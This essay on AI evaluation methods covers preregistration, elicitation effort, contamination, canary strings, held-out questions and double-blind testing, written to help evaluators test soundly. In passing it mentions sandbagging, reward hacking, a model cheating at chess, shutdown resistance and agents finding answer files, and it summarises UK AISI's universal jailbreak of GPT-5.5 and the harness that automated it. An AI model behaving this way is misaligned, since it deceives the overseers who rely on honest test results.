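Piloting an evaluation before registering it creates a bigger problem in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't easily run its whole trial in secret first, because recruiting and following patients takes years. A small AI team can run its entire evaluation, register the plan and repeat the test within two days, so a genuine registration date doesn't prove that the team wrote the plan before seeing results.

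If the pilot succeeded by luck, new runs will usually reveal it, because a chance finding has at most about a 5% probability of recurring in a single registered test. Preregistration helps less if the team tried many prompts and found one that happens to push this particular model towards the desired answer. The registered test will use the same prompt on the same model, probably with the same questions, so it will almost certainly succeed. The prompt's effect is real, but it is poor evidence for a general claim about how models behave.

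A dishonest team could also skip the second run and submit the pilot data as new. Third-party logs let readers check that every counted run took place after the registration date, but they don't reveal a pilot that the team ran through another account. An honest team can partly address this by publishing its pilot runs with the plan and stating how many configurations it tried.

Thomas and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy, which is to run the decisive test on a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, then registers it with a list of eligible model families and a rule for choosing among new releases. The test is run on the first eligible model released after registration, so nobody outside the labs can have tuned a prompt to it in advance.

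They tried this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models had to identify which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The correct answer was none, because the reviews predate widely available language models. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and had to pick the day on which the person ate fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs, so a finding that people ate less on the second day would be wrong. The tests covered 20 models from four companies and 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model received one item or ten at a time.

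A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. The researchers then tested each successful configuration on the next model. It failed in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). They also registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on it.

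Across all usable combinations of model and configuration in the published results, about 12% crossed the threshold in the review task and 24% in the diary task. Configurations that had already hacked one model crossed it again on the next model 26% of the time for reviews and 27% for diaries. Searching on the old model therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage in the diary task, which is what a good registration should achieve. In the review task, it still roughly doubled the chance of a false result. The diary threshold was also low enough that flipping a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach the required 53 about 31% of the time, which probably explains many of the remaining hacks.

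A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next eligible model. Waiting without registering gives much less protection, because the researcher can search for a new hack as soon as the model arrives. Four of the six models released after the registration date had at least one configuration that worked.

The proposal works well when a team uses a language model as a measuring tool, for instance to grade transcripts, or makes a general claim about leading models. It can't confirm a claim about one particular model. For example, a team's finding that o1-preview cheats at chess may be correct even if the next model plays fairly. The evidence so far comes from two tasks with two possible answers each, and agents working over many steps may not give similar figures.

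### Few register, and some have a good reason

Official guidance recommends preregistration, but few evaluators seem to do it. Zhu and Zhang describe completed examples as rare in research on language models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a project that collects information about AI tests into standard records. According to the appeal on Manifund, the project found the preregistration field filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks, or standard test sets.

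That 0.0% figure is probably a poor estimate of how many teams register. Reuel and colleagues fill their records largely by automatic extraction from published sources and leave commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, so they could easily miss a plan on OSF. The median benchmark also has only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled. The figure is better evidence that someone who looks up a benchmark won't find a registered plan, even if one exists.

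Some of the reluctance to preregister is reasonable. Researchers have debated whether preregistration belongs in the study of language models at all (Zhu and Zhang cite van Miltenburg and colleagues, 2021, and Søgaard and colleagues, 2023). One objection is that it suits discovery badly. Much of the most interesting work by small teams is noticing unexpected behaviour, and a team can't write a scoring rule for something it hasn't imagined. For example, anyone who looked only for what they had planned to count would have missed the invented phone number in the App Store test.

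A team that preregisters can still explore as much as it likes, provided that it labels the results as exploratory and tests them separately. Zhu and Zhang did this with their own failed test. When 22 of the 100 rankings changed after a day, they first called the problem "overnight drift", which suggested that something had changed on the provider's side. They then registered a follow-up in which they sent the same requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement was 80.5% between batches from the same day and 80.0% between batches from different days, so their first explanation was wrong.

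A small team needs this second step mainly for claims about rates. To measure how often agents invent details on a form, the team could use the first transcript to define what counts as an invented detail, register that definition, and then count the cases in a new set of runs.

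## How does a team show that it tried hard enough to draw out a capability?

A registered plan and a full set of transcripts don't help much if the harness kept the model from performing as well as it could. If the team with the flight-booking test had stopped at 10% instead of improving its harness, it could have published 50 genuine transcripts and a score that reflected the harness's step limit more than the model's ability.

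Meta's models scored poorly on CyberSecEval 2, the company's own set of hacking tests, and Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Other researchers then let the models reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the labs' safety work, describes the episode in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He adds that the model wasn't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion may have been right, but its test couldn't support it. In an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he notes that Meta listed the missing reasoning and tools as a limitation in the next version of the tests but kept the same method.

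### Trying too little and pushing too hard

The strength of the evidence that a model cannot do something depends mostly on how hard the team tried to get it to succeed, so ten failures with a good harness are stronger evidence than a hundred with a poor one.

A claim that something can happen is weaker if the team helped the model too much. If an agent completes a hacking task once, it doesn't matter that a better harness would have made it succeed more often, but readers will want to know how much the prompt helped. In a capability test, help is acceptable as long as it doesn't give away the solution, because real users also write careful prompts and supply tools. In a test of how a model tends to behave, even a small hint may produce the reported behaviour. For instance, how often models resist shutdown depends on the wording of their instructions.

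The same record of effort is useful for both kinds of claim. Suppose a team lists the 40 prompts it tried. If the model failed with all of them, the list is evidence that the team looked hard. If only one prompt led to cheating, readers can see from the list how much searching it took to find that prompt. A team that reports a behaviour can also remove parts of the prompt one at a time and publish the mildest version that still produces the behaviour.

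### How far a score can move

In the hacking test where UK AISI raised the token budget tenfold, from 10 million to 100 million, the agent had to break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. OpenAI reports gains of up to 59% from the larger budget, which would take an agent from, say, ten completed steps to about sixteen. The usual gain was presumably smaller. Even at 100 million tokens, the government institute hadn't found the model's limit. A team that could afford only 10 million would have had a single score and couldn't have told from it how much more the model could do.

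The harness can matter as much as the budget. A long task can fill the model's context window, which limits how much of the conversation it can use. Some harnesses deal with this through compaction, which condenses earlier material while keeping what the task still needs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges with compaction, so a team whose harness lacks compaction would underestimate the model.

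Scores also depend on how many attempts the team counts. AI Lab Watch reports that Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Anthropic faced a similar choice when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 42 difficult programming tasks. The model passed an average of 9.65 of them per attempt, or 23%, against a threshold of 50%. Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model solved it at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. The result under that rule can't be calculated from the average alone. It would be 23% if the model solved the same tasks every time, but the expected result would be 1 − 0.77¹⁰, or about 93%, if the model had an equal chance on every task. Stein-Perlman prefers the earlier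 rule, though he says a reasonable person at Anthropic disagrees with him.

Counting the best of several attempts makes the most sense when a user can easily tell which one worked. A hacker knows whether an attack succeeded, but someone who asks for legal advice ten times may not know which answer is right.

Several small weaknesses can also add up to a large one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an example with nine test settings. If each preserves 95% of the model's performance, together they preserve 0.95⁹, or 63%. At 90% each, they preserve only 39%. The paper warns that this calculation treats the settings as independent, whereas in practice a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

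### Two scores for one model

In early 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.2386 on a modified version of four tasks from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts from, and 1 matches a human expert's. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic scored the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.21, but METR had earlier scored it at 0.51 on the same four tasks. If these figures are right, the gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was about ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

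Anthropic confirms part of this account in its system card, where it names the four tasks and states that its scores are "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in internal infrastructure. The card's text doesn't give the 0.21 or the 0.51, so the comparison depends on Stein-Perlman's figures.

Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. But he had written in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that METR's way of reporting its results seemed complicated and that he hadn't investigated it. This matters because METR doesn't always count single attempts on RE-Bench. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) used a best-of-k harness, which makes several attempts and keeps the best, while Stein-Perlman says that Anthropic allowed only one. If METR's 0.51 also came from several attempts, some of the gap between the scores reflects a different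 way of counting. Anthropic's changes to the tasks may also explain some of it, and so may chance, since Anthropic ran one task only four times.

The disagreement is good evidence that two experienced evaluators can get very different scores from one model, but weak evidence that Anthropic did a bad job. An outsider would need a detailed account of both tests to tell how much of the gap came from effort, counting and changes to the tasks.

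### What OpenAI asks evaluators to do

In its playbook of May 2026, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a different harness for each.

| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do tasks of this kind | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have | The harness, tools and elicitation guidance; the tokens, cost and time; and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the situation in the claim |
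| One model does better than another | The same harness for both, or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand an attack | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The behaviour tested, the safeguards in place, the attack strategy, the harness and the budget |

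These three claims differ from the ones that small teams most often make. The playbook has no separate row for "the model cannot do this", so a team making that claim would have to start from the first row, use the strongest setup it can, and still fail to get the model to do the task.

A shared harness suits the second claim, and OpenAI gives METR's time-horizon estimates as a good example. But a shared harness can still favour one model. If model A depends on compaction and model B doesn't, a harness without compaction will make B look better relative to A than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI concedes that drawing out each model's best performance would ideally take a custom harness for every model and task, which is impractical.

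For the third claim, effort means the attacker's effort. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce prohibited hacking content for all the malicious requests OpenAI supplied. They then used OpenAI's Codex to build a harness that automatically inserted the pattern and kept it in place throughout a long conversation. A test using only simple prompts could have missed how severe the attack became with the harness.

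OpenAI also lists five hazards to check for. Reward hacking and contamination tend to raise a score. Refusals lower it, and so does sandbagging, when a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Broken problems, such as those missing a necessary file, usually lower it too. A team that claims a model cannot do something should therefore concentrate on the last three.

A team can rule out many broken tasks by publishing a working solution to each one. Anthropic prepares such solutions for its own tests. Refusals are harder to deal with. Anthropic can test a version of its model without the usual safeguards, but a small team that uses a closed model through a paid account normally can't. It can only report how many runs ended in a refusal and avoid counting those as evidence that the model lacks the skill. Sandbagging is also hard for small teams to check. METR and Apollo have had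 access to the reasoning records of OpenAI's models since GPT-5 to look for it, but most small teams don't have that access.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in more of the playbook's advice than the recommendation to use Codex. A strong harness makes its products look more capable. OpenAI also warns that safeguard tests with too large a budget can exaggerate a problem, which is true but convenient for a company whose safeguards are under test. A team that wants advice from elsewhere can use RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which covers design, implementation, execution and documentation. RAND is a nonprofit research institute, and philanthropic donors funded the work.

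In a footnote to the playbook, OpenAI says that more work is needed on how the harness affects tests of misalignment, because a harness that supports longer tasks may also change which unintended behaviours appear. The strongest harness may be the wrong choice for such a test. A team that wants to know how often agents cheat in ordinary use should probably copy an ordinary setup, then report how the rate changes under a few reasonable alternatives.

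### What an effort report contains

An effort report can fit on one page. For the flight-booking test, it might look like this (all the details are made up):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Exact version, tested through the paid interface from 4 to 9 May |
| Reasoning setting | High; medium scored lower in 20 practice runs |
| Harness | Version 1.3 in the public repository; condenses the conversation after 100,000 tokens and retries failed tool calls twice |
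| Tools | Flight search, fare rules and reservations; no web access |
| Budget | At most 1.6 million tokens per run |
| Attempts | 50 runs, each scored separately |
| Cost | $4.50 per run on average, $225 in total |
| Prompts | Six tried on practice tasks and five dropped; texts and scores in the repository |
| Refusals and crashes | One refusal and two crashes, all counted as failures |
| Success by budget | 24% at 200,000 tokens, 42% at 400,000, 56% at 800,000 and 60% at 1.6 million |

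The last row, a curve of score against budget, is probably the most useful part of the report. In this example, the final doubling added only four percentage points, so more tokens would probably not have helped much with this harness. If the score had jumped from 40% to 60% at that step, the team would have had good reason to expect more successes with a larger budget.

The team doesn't need separate runs for each point on the curve. If it records when each run succeeded, 50 runs with a high limit also give the score at every lower limit. This works only if the harness doesn't show the model the limit, because a model that knows its limit is low may work differently.

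Cost per success combines the score and the price. Before the team improved its harness, 10% of runs succeeded. If each run cost $3, a success cost $30 on average (3 ÷ 0.10). The improved harness costs $4.50 per run but succeeds 60% of the time, so a success costs $7.50. A reader who saw only the price per run would think the improved harness was more expensive.

The $30 is an average, and a particular user may pay more. Ten runs have a 35% chance of producing no successes (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and it takes 22 runs, or $66, to have a 90% chance of at least one. The average is also uncertain, because five successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true success rate between about 4% and 21%, which puts the expected cost between about $14 and $70.

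OpenAI recommends reporting this figure where a team can measure success over repeated attempts, because a low success rate may still be worrying if an attacker can afford to keep trying. A criminal who wants one working attack may consider $30 cheap and ignore nine failures, but an airline customer would care a lot about nine wrong bookings. The team therefore has to say how much a failed attempt matters in the situation it has in mind.

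If a team adjusts its prompt until the score on 50 tasks stops rising, part of the improvement may come from quirks of those tasks. METR's 2024 *Autonomy evals guide* describes how the organisation measured the effect of its own elicitation on new tasks, separate from the ones that had informed its harness. It also warns that the difficulty of these tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents too well, which would exaggerate the effect. A small team with 40 tasks could use ten to develop its prompts and report results only from the other 30.

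The team should also explain why it stopped improving the harness. Anthropic refines its prompts by studying failed runs, and a small team can do the same and publish what it finds. Suppose 15 of 20 failed runs ended because the model gave up early or formatted its answer incorrectly. The team then stopped too soon, since an ordinary user could fix both problems. If the model instead misunderstood the fare rules in those 15 runs after reading them several times, the failures are better evidence about the model.

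Outsiders have begun to ask the labs for similar detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the labs' reports on chemical and biological tests against STREAM, a reporting standard.

### What most papers leave out

Academic papers often omit even the date of the test. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a large research database, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. They used a DeepSeek language model to select, from titles and abstracts, 18,574 papers that tested a named model in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They also used it to extract details from the full text of 4,766 of these.

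They then compared each paper's model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. Among the 12,668 papers they could place on the scale, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

This figure relies heavily on estimated dates, because most papers don't say when the researchers ran the test. For the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Estimating a date too late makes the gap look larger, because the model is then compared with a newer rival. However, researchers who record their dates may be more careful about choosing a recent model, so 3.52 could be too low for the literature as a whole. Both figures support the conclusion that the typical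 paper tests a model that trails the best one available, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

The figures on missing details are more useful to a small team because they don't depend on the index. Only 18.4% of the full texts state the date of the test. Of the 524 that cover models with a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2%) say whether it was on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. For example, a paper might report that AI fails at clinical diagnosis when its authors tested a small, cheap model without reasoning, tools or web search.

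Better journals don't seem to solve the problem of incomplete reporting. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in the top tenth of journals. Of these papers, 96.9% named the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% said whether the model could use the web.

The larger audit also has limits. Gringras and Salahshoor registered a plan to use an OpenAI model for the extraction, then switched to DeepSeek's, partly because it was far cheaper. They disclosed the change and checked the new model against others. They estimate their search found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas they checked. Above all, they didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model or harness. An old model may well be the right choice for some questions.

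VERSIO-AI is a proposed 13-item checklist for improving reporting. A small team can easily state the date, the exact model and the reasoning setting, which is more than most of these papers report.

### What a small budget can support

After testing DeepSeek-V3, METR wrote that it couldn't confidently say how capable the model would be with much more elicitation effort, such as extra training to make it a better agent. A two-person team with a paid account has at least as much reason to say that further elicitation might change its results.

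A small team can also give readers more information for the same money by spending some of it on runs with a larger budget. Suppose a team has $3,000 and its standard run costs $3. It could buy 1,000 standard runs and measure the success rate at that one budget very precisely. Or it could buy 700 and spend the remaining $900 on 30 runs with ten times the budget. If success rises from 10% to 40%, those 30 runs will almost certainly show that the standard budget was too small. Thirty runs are too few to distinguish 10% from 15%, but they are enough for the team to learn whether its main result is badly misleading.

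Claims that a model can do something are much easier to support. If the model succeeds in 60% of runs and the successes are genuine, a larger budget is unlikely to show that 60% was too high. The team can report that figure as performance under its own conditions without claiming it is the most the model can do. The team can also compare two models using the same modest budget for each, as long as it limits its conclusion to that setup.

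A small team can be particularly effective at testing someone else's claim that a model cannot do something. The researchers who retested Meta's models let them reason and use tools, and one score of 100% was enough to show that Meta's method had missed the capability. They didn't need to find the best possible harness. A team can make its own negative result just as easy to challenge by releasing the harness and the failed runs, so that someone with a larger budget or a better idea can continue the work.

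## What do canary strings and held-out questions prove?

Contamination can raise a score even if the model lacks the ability being tested, whereas better elicitation raises it by letting the model show more of its ability. If the flight-booking tasks and their answers were online before the lab trained its model, the model may pick the right flight from memory, and a reader of the transcript would see only a quick success.

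Outsiders can't search a lab's training data for their test questions, so they rely on indirect methods. They can put a canary string in their test files and later check whether models reproduce it. They can also keep some questions unpublished and compare a model's scores on those with its scores on the published ones.

### How a canary string works

The best-known canary string comes from BIG-bench, a large public collection of language model tests from 2022. Every file contains the same random sequence of characters so that developers can find the files with a text search and leave them out of the training data.

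Outsiders can also use the string to test for exposure, by asking a model for it or by typing the first half and seeing whether the model completes it. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible values, so a correct answer can't be luck. But the tester has to rule out web access. In one informal test through Meta's website, Llama 3.1 405B looked up the BIG-bench string online. The tester then moved to another site, where the model gave the right string on the third prompt.

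A team that makes its own canary should check how much of it is random. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, has a 28-character canary, but 22 of those characters only spell out the test's name and the word "canary". The other six have about 17 million possible values, which is still hard to guess. However, the project also looks for near matches, because a model may remember a string imperfectly. A model that guessed the predictable part and made up the rest would match 79% of the characters, so the threshold for a near match has to be well above that.

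### What a completed canary leaves open

A model that completes a canary string was trained on text containing it, but that text may not have included any test questions. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* points out that people also quote the BIG-bench string in blog posts and forum threads. Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro reliably outputs the string and concludes that Google probably trained it on a broad set of benchmark data. That may be right, but the model could also have learned the string from a few forum threads about canaries.

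The evidence is much stronger if the model also reproduces the test material. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) summarises an experiment in which GPT-4-base, the model before OpenAI turned it into a chat assistant, reproduced the canary string and recalled large portions of code from 4 of the 19 tasks tested. OpenAI had already found and disclosed in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) that parts of BIG-bench got into the training data by accident, and it therefore left the benchmark out of its results.

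If a model fails to complete the canary string, that doesn't prove the lab kept the benchmark out of its training data. The string may have appeared too rarely for the model to memorise it, or somebody may have copied the questions to another website without it. The result also depends on how the request is worded. GPT-4o mini seemed unable to identify the benchmark and made up a short code when a tester wrote "BIG-BENCH", but it usually identified the benchmark when the tester wrote "BIG-bench".

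Some teams include a canary but never test whether models can reproduce it. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, put canaries in its private tasks but acknowledges that it didn't run this test. Those canaries could still help a developer filter the files out of training data, but they provided no evidence about whether the models in the study had seen the tasks.

### Do labs filter on canaries?

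Developers choose whether to filter out files that contain a canary string. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) notes that BIG-bench ended up in GPT-4's training data even though every file had the canary, partly because the method depends on developers knowing about the string and acting on it.

The string has continued to turn up in newer models. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The post also reports Dave Orr has confirmed that Google chooses not to filter on canaries and uses other methods to remove benchmark data. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says Google looks for the benchmark questions themselves. The commenter considers this the stronger method because it catches copies without a canary, but would prefer to use both. The post argues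 that Google's approach misses benchmarks nobody thought to include, as well as discussions that give away an answer without repeating the question.

A small team has reason to worry about this disagreement, because large companies are most likely to overlook tests like theirs. Google also can't search for questions the team never published, so if those questions leak, a canary may be the only way to identify them.

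Anthropic's case is less clear. According to the same post, the company's public statements strongly imply that it filters out documents containing canaries, yet Opus 4.5 reproduces the BIG-bench string. This doesn't prove that Anthropic skipped the filter, because an exact text search would miss a copy with a small change, such as an extra space or a line break in the middle.

Many smaller benchmarks include the BIG-bench string in their own canary, so that developers who filter out files containing that string also remove the smaller benchmark's files. A team still needs a string of its own, because a model that can reproduce only the BIG-bench string may never have been trained on the team's files.

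The private questions should have their own canary string that appears nowhere in public. A model that completes that string was almost certainly trained on text from the private files. *AgentFairBench* instead uses the same string in its public repository and on every private item. According to its documentation, if a model reproduces the string although its developers never had access to the repository, the private items must have leaked. But an outsider can rarely establish that a lab didn't download a public repository.

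### Comparing public and held-out questions

A held-out set, unlike a canary string, can show whether exposure to the questions changed a model's score. In the simplest design, a team writes 200 questions, publishes 100 chosen at random and keeps the rest private. The two halves should be about equally hard, so a model that never saw the public half should score about the same on both.

Suppose a later model answers 80 of 100 public questions correctly and 65 of 100 held-out ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.65 × 0.35/100), or about 6.2 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 27 points. This is good evidence of a real difference, but the team can estimate its size only roughly.

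Smaller effects are easy to miss. If the scores were 80% and 75%, the interval would run from about −7 to 17 points, which is compatible with no contamination. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, the team would need about 1,100 questions in each half. Asking the same 100 questions ten times averages out the model's variation from run to run, but a few unusually hard questions among the 100 can still shift the result.

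A model may score lower on the held-out questions than on the public ones because the held-out questions are harder. The team can check this with an older model whose training ended before the public questions went online. If the older model scores 60% on both halves, difficulty probably doesn't explain the newer model's gap. If it scores 70% on the public half and 55% on the held-out half, a 15-point gap in the newer model is no evidence of contamination.

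In 2024, researchers commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular public test of grade-school mathematics. The set was large enough to detect fairly small effects. Phi and Mistral models and some Llama models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. A model that showed no drop may still have trained on the old problems, since a model that can solve new problems gains little from having memorised others.

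A team can also divide public questions by whether they came out before or after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) recounts that GPT-4 solved all of 10 pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and none of a group of more recent ones, although OpenAI had claimed that GPT-4's Codeforces results were not contaminated. Newer problems might be harder, so Roberts and colleagues accounted for difficulty in a larger study. They found that GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but only if the problems came out before the cutoff, a pattern that difficulty alone wouldn't explain.

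*Harness or Model?* applied the same idea in 2026 by using only new problems for part of its test. The latest training cutoff among its models was 31 January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.8, so the researchers added 30 days and accepted only problems from after 2 March. They also recorded the cutoffs before any scored run and checked which model the lab was serving, because an unannounced switch to a newer model would have invalidated the control. Asking the model for its cutoff wasn't reliable, as DeepSeek's model gave three different dates. For a small team, new questions often take fewer resources than a large private set, but they stay new only until the next generation of models.

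### Four routes that stay open

A question can measure memory even if it has been kept completely secret. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes by which a model can get an answer without using the ability being tested. Keeping the questions private blocks only the first route in this table (the flight examples are made up).

| Route | How it could happen in the flight test | What helps |
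|---|---|---|
| Direct: the model trained on the questions | The tasks were on a public website | Keeping the questions unpublished |
| Derivative: the model trained on the source material | The team based its tasks on published customer complaints, including how the airline resolved them | Tracking sources, and writing questions that combine several |
| Temporal: the model already knows the outcome | A task asks for a fare forecast for a month that the training data covers | Asking about events after the cutoff |
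| Distributional: the model trained on many similar questions | Every booking follows a common practice template | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details, then comparing scores |
| Acquired: the agent finds the answer during the test | The answer file is in a folder the agent can open | Isolating the test and reading the transcripts |

The last route depends on the individual run, so the question writers can't guarantee that another team's test is clean. Agents have more ways to find an answer than chatbots do. In a coding test, for example, the project's version history may already contain the fix the agent is supposed to write.

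Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 41 documents, none of which addressed all five routes. The coders often disagreed about when a category applied, so the audit's more detailed counts are not very reliable.

### Who could see FrontierMath?

A team that calls its questions "held out" should say who can't see them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The previous best was 2.0%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of it.

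More than 60 mathematicians had helped create the FrontierMath problems without knowing about OpenAI's role, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Fortune (2025) reports that an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong, and that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and one reader in the LessWrong thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* told him to get that in writing.

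According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 questions, and had access to the questions and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. Besiroglu had described this set as Epoch's way to verify results independently. But the project's lead said that Epoch was still developing the set and couldn't vouch for o3's score until it had tested the model on those questions.

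OpenAI said it hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Nothing in these accounts shows otherwise, and the project's lead believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. Still, readers had assumed FrontierMath was an independent test with secret questions, when OpenAI owned the questions and had most of the answers. If Epoch had disclosed this with the first results, readers could have taken it into account.

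With only 50 held-out questions, Epoch could also easily have missed a moderate benefit from a model having seen the other 250. If a model scored 25% on those 250, its score on the held-out questions would have to fall to about 12% (6 of 50) before the gap was clearly larger than chance.

### Sending private questions to a lab

A small team reveals its questions to a lab whenever it tests a closed model through the lab's interface, even without a funding contract. As Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*, the lab receives the prompts as plain text. A promise not to store or train on them reduces the risk, but the evaluator has to trust the lab to keep it and avoid mistakes. A large evaluator may be able to negotiate such a promise, but a team of two usually has to accept the standard terms.

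The team can at least avoid sending the answers by grading with ordinary code or with an open-weight model on its own computer. If it instead uses a hosted language model as the grader and puts the answer key in the prompt, the company that runs the grader receives both the questions and the answers. Either way, the lab being tested will have its own model's attempts, some of which may be correct.

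A private set is least likely to be contaminated the first time a team uses it with a particular lab. A team with 300 private questions could use a different 100 for each of the lab's next three models. For its AILuminate safety test, MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed.

Google, MLCommons and several partners used some of these prompts to try out a technical solution. They ran the test in a secure enclave, where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that the company running the computer shouldn't be able to read it. Each side first checks a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software. The lab then uploads its model, the evaluator uploads its questions, and both approve the code before it runs. Only the agreed results leave the enclave. The partners tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way, and Singapore's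 AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. Trask and colleagues are more cautious in the technical report. Some of Google's code remained proprietary, so the partners couldn't inspect all of it. The evaluator AVERI knew this and accepted the setup. The pilot also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the report on what the enclave was running. The enclave made a leak much less likely, but the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent.

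Most small teams can't use this method yet, because the lab has to put its model in the enclave. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing costs, were the main obstacles, and a team of two has little capacity for either.

### Letting readers check a secret test

Secrecy protects the questions but makes the result harder to believe. Readers can't tell whether a hidden question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong, and they have only the team's word that the question set exists. Publishing every transcript would solve this, but each transcript contains the question, so a full release would make the set useless for testing future models.

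Publishing the transcripts doesn't spoil the result the team already has, because training on them can only affect later models. A team that wants to make one claim about current models should therefore usually publish everything. Secrecy is worth its drawbacks mainly if the team plans to reuse the questions.

A team that wants to reuse its questions can publish a sample of them. As with transcripts, a small random sample is enough to expose frequent mistakes. If 10% of the questions are flawed, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one flawed question. The sample has to be random, since a team could otherwise show only its best questions. For example, the team could number its questions, announce a date, and use that day's public lottery draw to choose which ones to publish. According to Our World in Data, only 12 of FrontierMath's 350 problems are public, which is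 enough to show readers the style but too few for a thorough check.

ISED, the Canadian ministry, advises evaluators to keep a large proportion of their questions private. It says that withholding only a small share offers little protection, because developers can generate similar questions from the published ones and train on those. It adds that evaluators are still debating how much to withhold.

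This advice conflicts with the best design for detecting contamination. With 200 questions, an even split gives a margin of error of about 12 points on the 15-point gap in the earlier example. With 20 public and 180 private questions, the margin rises to about 19 points, so the same gap could be due to chance. But a team that uses the uneven split has less need for the comparison, because it can report the score on the 180 private questions as its main result. An even split makes more sense if the team wants to find out whether a lab trained on the public half.

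Publishing a hash of the private set, as with a secret analysis plan, prevents the team from quietly dropping questions that gave an inconvenient result. If the team hashes each answer separately, it should add a long random string (a salt) to each one before hashing. Otherwise anyone could hash the four options of a multiple-choice question and see which one matches. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) use salted hashes, recorded on a blockchain, to lock in AI judges' scores before the judges learn which model wrote each answer. A small team could simply post its hashes on a public website that records the date.

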